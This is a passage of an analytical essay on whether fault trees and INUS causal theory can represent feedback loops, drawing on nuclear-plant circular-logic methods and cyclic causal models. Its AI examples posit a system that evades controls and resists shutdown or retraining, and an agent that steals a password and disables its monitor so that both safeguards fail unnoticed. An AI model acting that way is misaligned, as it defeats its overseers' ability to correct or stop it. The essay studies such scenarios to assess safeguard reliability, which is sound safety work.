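# Feedback loops in AI threat scenarios: what fault trees leave out and which methods can represent them

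## Fault trees, INUS conditions and feedback loops

A fault tree is a diagram that traces one unwanted outcome back, step by step, to the events that could cause it. The technique comes from engineering, and American aerospace and missile programmes used it in the 1960s. The nuclear industry took up this kind of risk calculation after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. Early in NASA's Apollo project, someone calculated that the chance of getting astronauts to the moon and back was unacceptably low, and the agency became reluctant to use such numbers until the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002) recounts this history and sets out the method as NASA now teaches it.

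Analysts of the dangers of advanced AI often list several things that must go wrong before the feared outcome happens, then ask how likely each one is. Many AI scenarios, though, contain feedback loops. For example, a more capable system earns more money, which buys more computing power ("compute"), which makes the next system more capable. A fault tree contains no loops, because no event in it may be among its own causes. This raises the question of whether fault trees are the wrong tool for such scenarios, and whether J. L. Mackie's theory of INUS conditions, the philosophical account of causes closest to fault trees, is wrong for the same reason.

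### A small fault tree

The outcome at the top of the tree is called the top event. Here it is "a company can no longer stop or correct its AI system". The analyst asks which immediate causes are necessary and sufficient for the top event, then repeats the question for each of those causes. Stamatelatos and colleagues advise the analyst to "think myopically". If no water comes out of a tap, for example, the immediate causes are that the tap is blocked or that no water reaches it. The analyst considers a burst pipe in the street only later, when asking why no water reaches the tap. The events at which the analyst stops are called basic events.

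Suppose the analyst stops after a single step, with three of them:

- A: the system is capable enough to get round the company's technical controls (probability 0.2).
- B: the system acts to avoid shutdown and retraining (probability 0.3).
- C: the company and its customers rely on the system so heavily that nobody can withdraw it by hand (probability 0.5).

The numbers are invented and refer to some fixed period. In this analysis the top event requires all three events, so they feed into an AND gate, whose output occurs only if every input occurs. If the three events are independent, the probability of the top event is the product of their probabilities, 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.03.

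Multiplying the probabilities of two events gives the probability of both only when the events are independent, meaning that neither makes the other more or less likely. In general, the probability of both equals the probability of one times the probability of the other given the first. Stamatelatos and colleagues show how large the error can be when independence is wrongly assumed. If three redundant components each fail one time in a thousand, and they fail independently, all three fail together one time in a billion. But if one per cent of failures come from a shared cause that disables all three at once, such as a manufacturing flaw, the joint failure happens about one time in a hundred thousand, which is ten thousand times more often.

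The other basic gate is the OR gate, whose output occurs if at least one input does. Suppose the example also includes an event D, in which someone steals a copy of the system and runs it where the company cannot reach it (probability 0.01). An OR gate under the top event now takes two inputs, D and the output of the AND gate. If all the input events are independent, the top event has probability 0.03 + 0.01 − (0.03 × 0.01) = 0.0397. Analysts often leave out the subtraction and accept 0.04, since the error is small and makes the risk look slightly worse than it is.

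A cut set is a set of basic events that together bring about the top event. It is minimal if every member is needed. The enlarged example has two minimal cut sets, {A, B, C} and {D}. The set {A, D} is also a cut set, but it is not minimal because D is sufficient alone. Engineers mainly want minimal cut sets from a tree because they list the distinct ways the outcome can come about, and a set with only one member identifies a single point of failure. *Actual causality in fault trees* (Caltais, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga, 2026) gives an example with nearly the same structure. In Utrecht, members of the public watch an underwater camera and ring an online doorbell when they see fish waiting at a lock. The lock operator can watch the same camera. The lock fails to open if the electricity fails, or if the public and the operator both miss the fish.

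Two restrictions of fault trees matter for loops. First, every event in a tree either occurs or does not. Capability comes in degrees, so event A has to be defined by a threshold ("capable enough to get round the controls"), which leaves out everything else about capability. Second, an ordinary tree represents the system at a given time and in a given configuration, which Stamatelatos and colleagues call a "snapshot".

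Risk analysts usually represent the order of events with an event sequence, which complements the fault tree. It starts from an initiating event and follows what happens next, with each probability conditional on the steps before it. In one of NASA's examples, hydrazine leaks from a fuel pump, the leak is large enough to explode if it ignites, and it meets an ignition source. An assessment of the space shuttle can contain tens of thousands of sequences, and hundreds of fault trees supply the causes and probabilities of the individual system failures. An account of an accident in this form is an event chain, a possibly branching sequence in which each event leads to the next. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson rejects event chains as a general model of accidents, partly because they run in only one direction, as fault trees do.

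### Mackie's short circuit

Philosophers arrived at a similar structure by asking what causal claims mean. In *Causes and Conditions*, Mackie (1965) imagines a house fire that experts attribute to a short circuit. The short circuit was not necessary for a fire, since an overturned oil stove could have started one too. It was not sufficient either, because the fire also needed inflammable material nearby and the absence of a well-placed sprinkler.

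Mackie answers that the short circuit belonged to a group of conditions that were together sufficient for the fire. The group included the inflammable material and the absence of a sprinkler, and the rest of the group would not have produced the fire without the short circuit. The group was unnecessary, because other groups could also have started a fire. So the short circuit was an *insufficient* but *necessary* part of an *unnecessary* but *sufficient* condition, and the initials give the name INUS. Mackie points out that "necessary" is a little too strong, because some other spark might have taken the short circuit's place. The part only has to be non-redundant, meaning that if it is removed and not replaced, the remaining conditions are no longer sufficient.

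A is an INUS condition of a result P if, for some X and some Y, the formula "(A and X) or Y" is necessary and sufficient for P, while neither A alone nor X alone is sufficient. In the fire example, A is the short circuit, X is the inflammable material together with the missing sprinkler, and Y covers all the other ways the house might have caught fire. Someone who says that A caused P on a particular occasion usually also means that A and X were both present and that the routes in Y that do not involve A were absent.

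Mackie's account fits fault trees closely. In the enlarged example, the top event occurs exactly when "(A and B and C) or D" is true, where A is the system's ability to get round the controls. If X is "B and C" and Y is D, the formula has Mackie's form, "(A and X) or Y". Neither A nor X alone brings about the top event, because {A, B, C} is a minimal cut set. The same reasoning applies to every member of any minimal cut set with at least two members, provided that the tree has at least one other minimal cut set.

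When the proviso fails, a factor is not strictly an INUS condition. D is sufficient for the top event by itself, so it is not an insufficient part of anything. The original tree has only the AND gate, so there is no Y, and A, B and C are each necessary for the top event. Mackie calls factors of both kinds "at least" INUS conditions, a phrase that also covers ordinary INUS conditions. Every member of a minimal cut set is therefore at least an INUS condition of the top event.

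Caltais and colleagues prove something similar using a different theory of causation, that of the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl. Halpern and Pearl define the "actual causes" of an event by asking, roughly, whether the event would still have happened if the candidate cause had been absent and certain other factors had been held fixed. Caltais and colleagues show that if the events in one minimal cut set have occurred and no other basic events have, each event in the set is an actual cause of the top event under all three versions of this definition.

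The one real difference between Mackie's formula and a fault tree is that the formula has gaps, which an analyst fills in to build the tree. A person can know that the short circuit caused the fire without being able to list everything in X or Y. A fault tree is only as complete as the analyst's list. Its conditions are therefore "necessary and sufficient" only within the tree, because the outcome may also happen in ways the analyst left out.

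### Cycles, and the loop in the AI example

A directed graph is a set of points joined by arrows. In a causal diagram the points are events or quantities, and each arrow runs from a cause to its effect. A cycle is a path that follows the arrows and comes back to where it started, and a graph without cycles is acyclic. Caltais and colleagues put this into their definition: a fault tree is a directed acyclic graph with a single top event, in which every point is either a basic event or a gate. (One event may feed two gates, so the "tree" need not look much like one.)

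A feedback loop is a path of influence that starts at a quantity and returns to it. In a reinforcing loop, a change in the quantity comes back as a further push in the same direction, so the change grows larger than it would have been. In a balancing loop, it comes back as a push in the opposite direction. A thermostat works through a balancing loop, and so does an AI company that tightens its controls after every incident and has fewer incidents as a result. A loop is reinforcing if the number of arrows along which more of one thing means *less* of the next is even, including zero, and balancing if that number is odd. A reinforcing loop can amplify a decline as well as a rise.

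The main example from here on is the reinforcing loop mentioned at the start, in which capability brings in revenue, revenue buys compute, and compute raises capability. Friar (2026), OpenAI's chief financial officer, describes this loop as the company's business model in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*. She calls it a "flywheel", says that "the cycle compounds", and gives three years of figures.

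| Year | Compute (gigawatts) | Annual recurring revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 | $2 billion |
| 2024 | 0.6 | $6 billion |
| 2025 | about 1.9 | over $20 billion |

That is roughly ten billion dollars of revenue per gigawatt in every year. A loop would be expected to produce this steady ratio, but the ratio does not prove that one exists. If outside investors paid for all the compute, and compute limited how many customers the company could serve, the table would look the same even though revenue had no influence on compute. Friar also reads the figures as an effect of compute on revenue when she says that more compute would have brought faster adoption. The evidence she gives for the influence of revenue on compute is her statement that revenue funds the next round. OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (2026), a July successor to her essay, describes the same loop but names private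 capital and commercial partnerships as sources of support alongside product revenue. The loop is plausible and an insider vouches for it, which is enough for an example, although nobody has measured its strength here.

The loop affects two events in the small tree. More compute raises capability, which makes event A more likely because a more capable system is better able to get round the controls. Revenue comes from customers' growing use of the system, which makes event C more likely because heavy use leads the company and its customers to depend on it. These causes also reinforce each other, since greater capability attracts more users, and those users pay for more compute. Event B, the system's tendency to avoid shutdown, has no obvious place in the loop. The tree does not show this feedback, because A and C are basic events with nothing beneath them and no arrows between them.

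### Three meanings of "loop"

The word "loop" covers at least three different things, and a ring of arrows on a whiteboard could stand for any of them.

One is circular logic, where a statement rests on itself. Suppose an analyst writes that human oversight fails whenever the monitoring software fails, and that the monitoring software fails whenever human oversight fails, and gives no other cause for either. Both statements are true whether both have failed or neither has, so the model doesn't determine which is the case. In a fault tree, this is called a logical loop, where a gate is, through other gates, one of its own inputs. NASA's analysts have instructions to remove such loops. Caltais and colleagues give a related reason why causal models in the Halpern–Pearl tradition are usually acyclic, which is that their equations then have exactly one solution for any given set of circumstances.

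Mutual causation at one moment is different. When two playing cards lean against each other, each holds the other up, and neither was in place first. This is logically consistent and physically possible, but each card's position depends on the other's at the same instant.

Feedback can also occur over time, when a quantity affects its own later values. The capability of this year's model helps earn next year's revenue, which pays for compute that trains a model the year after. Friar says that a company must commit to compute years in advance, so the delays are long. Capability as a quantity is therefore among its own causes, although the capability of a particular model on a particular date does not cause itself.

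The claim to be tested is that fault trees cannot represent the loops in AI threat scenarios, because fault trees are acyclic and acyclic models cannot represent loops. The similar objection to INUS conditions needs a separate argument, since Mackie's definition contains no diagram that could be cyclic or acyclic. A model might "represent" a loop in any of three senses. It might include the loop itself. It might only give the right probability for the top event, whether or not it includes the loop. Or it might show how the quantities change over the years, in particular whether capability levels off or runs away.

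## What happens when a fault tree contains circular logic

A power station needs cooling water to keep generating electricity, and the pumps that move the water need electricity. An analyst can draw separate fault trees for loss of power and loss of water without noticing a problem. When the analyst joins the trees, however, each loss appears beneath the other, and some branches never reach a basic event. Nuclear risk analysts routinely encounter such logical loops.

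*Analytic Methods to Calculate Fault Trees with Loops* (Porotsky, 2016) objects to NASA's advice to simply cut such loops, because the remaining tree has to be equivalent to the original. Finding an equivalent tree requires a little algebra and at least one fact that the original tree does not contain.

### Power and water

Let P be the event that the power supply has failed, and W the event that the water supply has failed. Four basic events matter:

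- p: the power supply has a fault of its own (probability 0.01).
- w: the water supply has a fault of its own (probability 0.01).
- s: the spare cooling, which would let the power supply run without the water, has failed (probability 0.1).
- t: the pumps' spare source of electricity has failed (probability 0.1).

The numbers are invented and the events are independent. Power fails if it has a fault of its own, or if the water fails while the spare cooling is out of action. The same goes for water, with the roles exchanged. Engineers write this with a plus sign for OR and with letters side by side for AND:

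P = p + sW

W = w + tP

Substituting the second equation into the first gives P = p + sw + stP. The last term is the loop, because it makes power failure, combined with the failure of both backups, a cause of power failure.

Much of the published work on this problem comes from the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute. One paper from the institute, *Logical Loop Breaking Method in Fault Tree Analysis* (Jung, Yang and Ha, 2005), represents such loops as X = a + bX, where a covers everything that causes X without the loop and b is the condition under which the loop is closed. In the example, a is p + sw and b is st.

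The equation has the general solution X = a + bG, where G can be any event, even one unrelated to the system. Substituting a + bG for X on the right-hand side gives a + b(a + bG), which expands to a + ab + bG. Since ab occurs only when a does, it adds nothing to a, and the expression reduces to a + bG.

Porotsky shows where this freedom comes from by working through the possible cases. X must be true if a is true, and false if a and b are both false. The equation reduces to X = X only when a is false and b is true, and X can then be either true or false. In the example, this happens when both backups have failed and neither supply has a fault of its own. The equations then allow power and water to be either both working or both down.

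### Why analysts usually keep only X = a

A fixed point of a formula is a value that the formula returns unchanged. If G never occurs, the solution is X = a, the *least* fixed point, where X occurs in as few circumstances as the equation permits. If G always occurs, the solution is X = a + b, the *greatest* fixed point, where X occurs in as many as it permits. All other solutions lie between these two.

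Repeated substitution can lead to either the least or the greatest solution. Yang, Han and Jin, in *Treatment of Logical Loops in PSA for Risk Based Decision Making*, describe a version that begins by ignoring the dependencies. In the example, it starts from P = p and W = w. The next round gives P = p + sw and W = w + tp. The round after that gives P = p + sw + stp, but stp adds nothing because p is enough by itself, so the substitution has settled on the least solution. Starting instead from the assumption that both supplies are down gives P = p + sw + st, the greatest solution.

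Jung and colleagues keep X = a because, by definition, the events in a cut set guarantee the top event whenever they all occur. P must be true if p occurs, or if s and w both occur. But if only s and t occur, the equation reduces to P = P, which does not guarantee that P is true. The minimal cut sets are therefore {p} and {s, w}. In practice, the analyst or a program works downwards from P and deletes any combination that leads back to a gate already passed.

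This reasoning correctly shows that the equations alone do not make {s, t} sufficient for a power failure. However, {s, t} might be sufficient given a further fact about the plant.

### Whether the systems were running at the start

If power and water are both running when both backups break, the power station keeps driving the pumps and the pumps keep cooling the power station. Neither system fails, so the least solution is correct here.

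Now suppose the whole plant is shut down and the operators want to start it. Without backup cooling, they cannot start the power supply until water flows, and without backup electricity, they cannot start the pumps until they have power. The failure of both backups is enough to keep everything off, even though nothing is wrong with either main supply, so the greatest solution is the correct one in this case.

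| | Both running at the start | Neither running at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Correct solution | P = p + sw | P = p + sw + st |
| Minimal cut sets | {p}, {s, w} | {p}, {s, w}, {s, t} |
| Probability that power fails | about 0.011 | about 0.021 |
| Share of that probability in which p occurs | 91% | 48% |
| Share in which s contributes through a cut set | 9% | 52% |

The probability nearly doubles, and the best single improvement changes too. A manager who has money for only one should spend it on reducing the power supply's own faults if the plant is already running, but spare cooling matters slightly more if the plant has to start from cold.

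Lim, Han and Yang (2011), in *How to Avoid the Generation of Circular Logic in a FTA*, turn this into a general rule. When the analysis returns to the system it began with, the analyst enters that system's failure as true if the system is on standby, since a machine that is switched off gives no more support than a broken one. If the system is running, the analyst enters its failure as false. A generator on standby cannot start if its internal electricity source is dead and its manual starter has failed, because nothing powers the device that sends the start signal. For a running generator, losing the internal source and the internal cooling device does not matter in the same way, because the generator itself powers the external cooler.

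*Characteristics of a Circular Logic and Its Treatment* (Lim, Han and Yang, 2007) describes both cases for a single diesel generator in the risk model of units 3 and 4 of the Ulchin nuclear plant in South Korea. The generator's start signal comes from a control system that draws electricity from a battery or from a supply that the generator feeds. While the generator is idle, only the battery can power the control system, so the loop event has to be set to true. The generator also powers the fans that cool its room. It can start without them, presumably because a room takes time to heat up, so in this loop the same event has to be set to false. Any single rule for the generator would therefore have been wrong for one of the two loops.

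Jung and colleagues also allow for start-up, though less explicitly. They sort logical loops into three types. Types B (nonsensical) and C (proper) both get the solution X = a, so the distinction between them doesn't affect the calculation. Type A loops are also nonsensical, but an analyst has to correct them by hand. In their example, a diesel generator has to start when the plant has no other power. Starting it takes direct current from a battery or a battery charger, but the charger needs electricity that the generator isn't producing yet. They therefore remove the charger, so that a battery failure alone cuts off the direct current. This is equivalent to setting the charger's failure to true, which is the greatest solution for this loop. Using X = a would have hidden a real way for the generator to fail.

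The starting state does not always determine which solution is correct. Rauzy (2003), in *A new methodology to handle Boolean models with loops*, names reliability networks as a typical source of looped equations. Suppose two relay stations can each receive messages from a transmitter or from the other station. If both lose contact with the transmitter, the equations still allow a solution in which each station has new messages because the other has them. In reality, no new message can reach either station, even though both were working a moment earlier. Power and water are different because the power station brings in energy from its fuel. The rule for running systems therefore holds only where the two systems can keep each other going, and an analyst has to know that from the engineering.

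Porotsky shows that repairs add a further complication. Suppose a fault shuts down the power supply, both backups then fail, and engineers repair the original fault. The power supply stays off because it has no cooling, and the pumps stay off because they have no electricity. If the backups had failed without the original fault, power would have stayed on. The current faults are the same in both histories, namely the two failed backups, but the outcomes differ. Porotsky proves that the least solution is the only one a system can reach if it starts with no faults, nobody repairs anything, and the tree uses only AND and OR gates, which means that a loop can then pass on a failure but cannot start one.

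The arbitrary event G therefore stands for the initial state of X, which the equations leave out. An analyst who does not know that state can add it as another basic event, u, "both supplies were down to begin with". The result, P = p + sw + stu, is an ordinary fault tree with no loop, and it covers both starting states.

### Loops in full-size models

Jung and colleagues counted 2,650 logical loops in the core-damage fault tree for Ulchin units 3 and 4, along with 17 events whose equations have the form X = a + bX and 46 with the simpler form X = a + X. The much larger number of loops suggests that many of them are different paths through the same few dependencies.

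*Identifying and resolving circular logic in fault trees* (2013), a conference paper listed by Oak Ridge National Laboratory, describes similar work on the AP1000 reactor. The analysts used software to find the loops, then mapped the dependencies to decide where to break each loop. They created or changed about seventy "transfers", the links through which one system's fault tree draws on another's. The basic problem was that system A needs system B to start up, and later B needs A to keep running. These dependencies apply at different times, but a fault tree treats them as simultaneous, which creates the loop.

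Breaking a loop carelessly produces two kinds of error, one of which is a missing cut set, as the small example shows. Suppose an analyst breaks the loop by deleting water's dependence on power, which leaves W = w. The tree for power is still correct, p + sw. The tree for water is missing the cut set {t, p}, because water also fails when the power supply has a fault and the pumps' spare electricity has gone. Where to break the loop therefore depends on which failure is at the top of the tree. Yang and colleagues warn that, as a result of such errors, staff who see no cut set connecting two systems may take one out of service for maintenance, believing that this cannot affect the other.

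The manual method can also make the opposite error, a false cut set. Yang and colleagues tested the method on a simplified model of a CANDU reactor (a Canadian design) whose support systems formed five loops. One correct cut set for core damage had four members: a disturbance at the plant, the loss of emergency power, the failure of the backup that lets normal power run without service water, and a hardware fault in the compressed-air system. The manually broken tree gave the same set without the compressed-air fault. In that version, the backup's failure contributes to core damage even though nothing has gone wrong with the service water. The manual method also understated the importance of the power system's own hardware and overstated that of the backup, the same distortion as in the table above. Because the test used assumed failure rates, it shows that the error can happen but gives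 little idea of its usual size.

Under the nuclear industry's standard for risk assessment, analysts should break loops without needlessly overstating or understating the risk. This leaves room for judgement. In *Development of an analytical method to break logical loops*, Jung and Han (2005) suggest that breaking loops inconsistently by hand could be a major source of uncertainty in fault tree analysis.

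Software can do much of this work. AltaRica 3.0, a language for modelling safety-critical systems, recalculates the variables after each event until they reach a fixed point. *Automated generation of minimal cut sets from AltaRica 3.0 models* (Prosvirnova and Rauzy, 2015) shows how to extract cut sets from such models even when they contain instantaneous loops. *Analysis of Cyclic Fault Propagation via ASP* (Bozzano, Cimatti and colleagues, 2022) uses a form of logic programming that rejects any conclusion supported only by itself. *Efficient Analysis of Cyclic Redundancy Architectures via Boolean Fault Propagation*, from the same group, reports analyses of cyclic designs with thousands of components. The ban on cycles therefore applies to the finished diagram. Analysts can start from equations with loops and still obtain correct cut sets, as long as they know which solution fits the physical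 system.

### Two AI safeguards that rely on each other

The same equations fit a case in AI safety. Suppose a company runs an AI agent behind two safeguards. One is a monitor, a second model that reads the agent's actions and alerts staff to suspicious ones. The other is a set of access controls, which stop the agent from changing anything outside its task. The monitor relies on the access controls, because an agent that could edit the monitor's settings could switch it off. The access controls rely on the monitor, because staff learn from its alerts that the agent has obtained a password it should not have.

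In this invented example, P now means that the monitor has failed, and W means that the access controls have failed. The monitor's own fault is p, and the access controls' own fault is w. The condition s means that the company has no protected second monitor, and t means that staff have no other way to notice a stolen password. The probabilities are the same as before.

Harm requires both safeguards to fail. If they were independent, the probability would be 0.01 × 0.01, or one in ten thousand. If they rely on each other and both work on the first day, both fail when {p, t}, {w, s} or {p, w} occurs. The probability is then about 0.0021, roughly twenty times higher. Bozzano and colleagues give a starker example from engineering, in which a vehicle loses ground control only if both its hydraulic and electric controls fail. If the failure of either can bring down the other, one fault is enough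 to lose control, despite the apparent redundancy.

If neither safeguard was working at the start, {s, t} also becomes a cut set, and the probability rises to about 0.012. Both safeguards could start out not working even if neither has a lasting fault. For example, an earlier version of the agent might have obtained a password and altered the monitor before the company put the two safeguards into service together.

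An engineer can usually see whether a generator is turning, but it is harder to find out whether a monitor was sound on its first day. This is particularly true if the company trusts the access controls because the monitor has raised no alert, and trusts the monitor because the access controls protect it. The company can use the extra basic event u to represent the possibility that neither safeguard worked at the start. If it gives u a probability of 0.2, independent of the other events, the probability that both safeguards fail is about 0.004. More usefully, the new cut set {s, t, u} points to three possible remedies: a protected second monitor, another way to detect stolen passwords, or a test that does not depend on either safeguard.

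Porotsky's point about repairs also applies here. A company might fix the flaw through which the agent first obtained a password. If the agent has disabled the monitor by then, and the company has no second monitor or other check on passwords, both safeguards stay down after the repair. Staff who looked only for current faults in the access controls would find none.

### Why one trip round the loop is enough

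In the power and water example, the term stp dropped out because p already covered it. A fault in the power supply stops the water, and the lack of water would then stop the power supply, which has already stopped. An event either has occurred or has not, so going round a loop of events a second time adds nothing.

In the loop of capability, revenue and compute, the second trip around matters a great deal because each trip starts from a higher level than the last. An analyst can force this loop into the algebra by setting a threshold for each quantity. If all three start below their thresholds, the least solution gives a sensible answer about which events outside the loop would be enough to push capability over its threshold. A large outside investment might be one.

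The algebra doesn't represent the strength of the loop. If each gain in capability produces a further gain a tenth as large, growth soon fades, but if the further gain is twice as large, growth accelerates. Both loops have the same Boolean equation, so telling them apart requires a measure of loop gain. The algebra also doesn't represent durations. Bozzano and colleagues show that when failures spread through AND and OR conditions and nobody repairs anything, the system passes through at most as many distinct states as it has components before it settles. A system with three components therefore passes through at most three states, whether each step takes a second or a year.

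Balancing loops fit even less well. Suppose a company tightens its controls after every incident. An incident happens exactly when controls are loose, and controls are loose exactly when there has been no incident. Written as Boolean equations without dates, these conditions imply that an incident happens exactly when it does not happen, so the equations have no solution, least or greatest. Adding dates removes the contradiction. Loose controls lead to an incident this year, tight controls prevent one next year, the company relaxes them, and the cycle repeats.

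## Whether INUS conditions allow causes that form a circle

Mackie's definition of an INUS condition does not rule out causes that form a circle. It covers only which combinations of factors are sufficient or necessary for a result, and it leaves open which factor comes first. INUS conditions closely match the minimal cut sets of a fault tree, but the definition does not include the fault tree's requirement to be acyclic. Mackie discusses the direction of causation separately, near the end of his 1965 paper, and says he cannot hope to resolve the question completely.

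### Direction as a separate requirement

The definition alone does not separate causes from effects, so it would make every cause form a circle with its own effect. Suppose a house catches fire exactly when "(A and X) or Y" is true, where A is a short circuit and Y covers the other routes to a fire, such as an overturned stove. Then "fire and not Y" is sufficient for a short circuit, because only the route through A is left. "Not Y" alone is not sufficient, because plenty of houses have neither Y nor a short circuit. The fire is therefore a non-redundant part of a sufficient condition for the short circuit. Mackie accepts that, in general, if A is at least an INUS condition of P, then P is at least an INUS condition of A, provided that something is necessary and sufficient for A.

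Mackie therefore adds a relation called causal priority, which runs only from cause to effect. He distinguishes it from order in time, because he finds backward causation conceivable, although he thinks it does not happen. He also distinguishes it from control. People can often discover which of two things is the cause by manipulating one, but they must already know that their actions are causally prior to the results. To explain the direction of causal priority, he tentatively borrows an idea from Karl Popper. A stone dropped into a pool explains the circular waves that spread from it, whereas waves closing in on a point from all sides would need a single earlier event to coordinate them.

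If A and P are particular events, causal priority prevents each from causing the other. Ruling out a longer ring, in which A causes B, B causes C and C causes A, requires a further assumption, such as that causes always precede their effects. Mackie's 1974 book, *The Cement of the Universe*, keeps the INUS condition, and *Mackie Remixed* (Strevens 2007) states it in much the same words as the earlier paper. According to a set of university notes, *Notes on Chapter 1 of Mackie's The Cement of the Universe*, the book also requires cause and effect to be distinct events. This requirement stops an event from causing itself but does not rule out a longer ring.

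Later regularity theorists also treated the direction of causation as something to add to the regularity analysis. Papineau (1978) discusses a falling barometer, which together with suitable atmospheric conditions can be sufficient for the weather that follows without causing it. He refines the analysis so that it yields this direction without relying on time.

### Kinds of event and particular events

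Poverty causes illness, and illness causes poverty. Both statements can be true because they are about kinds of event, but particular events do not form a circle. For example, a wage-earner's illness in March leaves the household poor in April, and that poverty contributes to a separate illness in May.

Mackie's theory covers both sorts of statement. One of his general examples is that restricting credit causes unemployment, which he takes to mean that, in economies of a certain type, credit restriction is a non-redundant part of one sufficient condition for unemployment. The same reading works for poverty and illness. Illness without sick pay is sufficient for a household to become poor, and so is losing a job. Poverty combined with damp housing is sufficient for someone to fall ill, and so is a serious infection. Illness and poverty are then INUS conditions of each other.

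These statements need a delay, such as "in the following month", because without one they form a pair of looped equations, like those for power and water, with more than one fixed point. An analyst can apply the delayed statements month by month, and the causes of any particular illness all lie in earlier months.

A theory of causation that excluded circles among kinds of event would leave out much of science. Clarke, Leuridan and Williamson (2013), in *Modelling mechanisms with causal cycles*, surveyed the 790 images in a medical textbook and found 154 that represented causal processes, of which 51 were at least partly cyclic. One of their detailed examples is obstructive sleep apnoea, in which the throat repeatedly closes during sleep. It strains the heart and can contribute to heart failure, which can in turn bring on apnoea.

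The loop of capability, revenue and compute is also a circle among kinds of event, since no particular model is among its own causes.

### Coincidence Analysis

Michael Baumgartner, a philosopher at the University of Bergen, has turned the INUS theory into Coincidence Analysis, a method for finding causes in data. Its input is a table showing, for instance, which factors are present in each case. The method first looks for minimal sufficient conditions of each possible outcome. It then joins these with "or" until they cover the cases in which the outcome occurs, and removes anything redundant. *cna*, Baumgartner and Ambühl's guide to the software, lists "causal cycles and feedbacks" among the structures it can analyse.

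The software's manual defines a cycle in Mackie's terms. According to R Documentation's *Detect cyclic substructures in complex solution formulas (csf)*, a structure is cyclic if it contains a sequence in which every element is an INUS condition of the next and the last element is the same as the first. R Documentation's *Perform Coincidence Analysis* shows that the main function returns cyclic models by default, so a user who wants only acyclic ones has to change a setting.

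Inferring useful cyclic models from real data is much harder. According to R Documentation, data that fit a cyclic model are typically "massively ambiguous", meaning that many different models fit them. In one example, the software finds 47 models for one data set, some cyclic and some not.

The poverty example shows where the ambiguity comes from. Imagine a town where nobody has sick pay and all poor households live in damp housing. A household is poor exactly when someone in it is ill or has lost a job, and someone in it is ill exactly when the household is poor or has caught an infection. If a researcher surveys the town once, after all these effects have had time to occur, she will find an ill person in every poor household and in no other. "Illness makes households poor" and "poverty makes people ill" both fit these data perfectly. A method that removes redundant factors would even discard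 job loss as a cause of poverty, because every household that has lost a job also contains an ill person.

Monthly records would help, because the researcher could see whether illness or poverty came first in each household. The software also lets users specify that some factors cannot cause others, which would be a natural way to rule out May's events as causes of April's. The definition allows causes that form a circle, so the difficulty is in inferring the circle from undated data.

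Describing capability only as present or absent is still crude. Mackie's paper briefly extends his account to quantities, where the size of an effect depends on the sizes of several factors. He calls the complete set of factors the total cause, which corresponds to a necessary and sufficient condition. Each factor is a partial cause, which corresponds to an INUS condition. A full account must also give the equation that relates the effect to its causes, and causes that form a circle start to create mathematical problems once this equation is required.

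### When quantities determine each other

A structural causal model is a set of equations, each giving the value of one quantity in terms of its direct causes. To represent an intervention, the analyst replaces one equation with a fixed value and leaves the others unchanged. The analyst can work through the equations in order if the causal diagram is acyclic, but if it contains a cycle, there is no equation to start from. *Foundations of Structural Causal Models with Cycles and Latent Variables* (2016), by Bongers, Forré, Peters and Mooij, covers cyclic models, whose equations can have one solution, none or many.

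Let x be capability and y the compute that its revenue buys, both in arbitrary units:

x = ky + 1

y = kx

The 1 stands for capability the company gets from other sources, such as outside funding. Both links have the same strength, k, to keep the arithmetic short. Substituting the second equation into the first gives x = k²x + 1, so x = 1/(1 − k²).

The solution is x = 1.33 when k = 0.5 and x = −2.27 when k = 1.2. When k = 1, the equations reduce to x = x + 1, which has no solution. If k = 1 and the company has no other source of capability, the equations become x = y and y = x, so x and y can be any number as long as they are equal.

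The equations do not describe how x and y reach their values. Suppose the company starts with no compute bought with revenue and the two quantities update in turn, so that revenue from each round's capability buys the compute used in the next.

| Round | x with k = 0.5 | x with k = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 2.44 |
| 3 | 1.31 | 4.51 |
| 4 | 1.33 | 7.50 |
| 5 | 1.33 | 11.80 |

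The process settles at the algebraic solution when k = 0.5, but when k = 1.2 it grows without limit instead of approaching the algebraic solution of −2.27. That value is still a fixed point, but any small departure from it grows by 44% per round.

Negative capability is an obvious warning sign, but the algebra can also mislead in a way that is easier to miss. In the actual process, doubling outside funding, so that the 1 becomes a 2, doubles capability in every round. With k = 1.2, however, the algebraic solution moves from −2.27 to −4.55, as if extra funding lowered capability.

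A cyclic model therefore needs more than a unique solution. Clarke and colleagues discuss a theorem about when the shape of a cyclic diagram shows which quantities are statistically independent. The theorem required a unique solution, but Radford Neal found a counterexample. He suggested also requiring that repeated updating along the causal arrows can reach the solution. The model with k = 0.5 meets this condition, but the model with k = 1.2 does not.

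Clarke and colleagues recommend different methods for static and dynamic problems. In a static problem, the loop has reached equilibrium and only that equilibrium matters, as in their example of the thyroid, whose hormone suppresses the signals that stimulate its own production. In a dynamic problem, the change over time matters. After a head injury, for example, the brain swells, which raises the pressure in the skull and deprives the brain of oxygen. The lack of oxygen does further damage, which causes more swelling. They give each variable a date in this example, because a change in the oxygen supply affects its *later* value. With k = 1.2, the AI example is also a dynamic problem, because the process has no equilibrium to reach.

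For static problems, they convert the cyclic diagram into an acyclic one that describes the probabilities at equilibrium, but its arrows no longer stand for causes. Gebharter and Schurz (2016), in *A Modeling Approach for Mechanisms Featuring Causal Cycles*, object that such a diagram cannot be used to predict the effects of interventions. In their example, a sensor measures a room's temperature and controls an air conditioner, which changes the temperature. A person sets the air conditioner with a knob. Turning the knob should change the sensor's reading, but a calculation from the acyclic diagram can imply that it doesn't.

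Gebharter and Schurz keep the cyclic diagram but change the rule for reading it. Under the usual rule, each variable is independent of everything that is not among its effects, once its direct causes are known. In a ring of four variables, every variable is an effect of every other, so the usual rule implies no independence. But if the second and fourth variables are held constant, the first should not be able to influence the third. Under the alternative rule, d-separation, two variables are independent if no path between them remains open, so the first and third are independent in this case, as expected. This is a better treatment of the thermostat, since the purpose of a causal model is largely to predict the effects of interventions. It still describes a system at equilibrium, and Gebharter and Schurz also use dated variables for changes over time.

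### Whether any single turn is necessary

Another argument against INUS conditions concerns necessity. According to the notes on Mackie's 1974 book, the core of the ordinary idea of causation is that the effect would not have happened, in the circumstances, without the cause. But blocking one turn of a reinforcing loop may only delay the outcome, in which case no single turn seems necessary, even though the loop as a whole is responsible.

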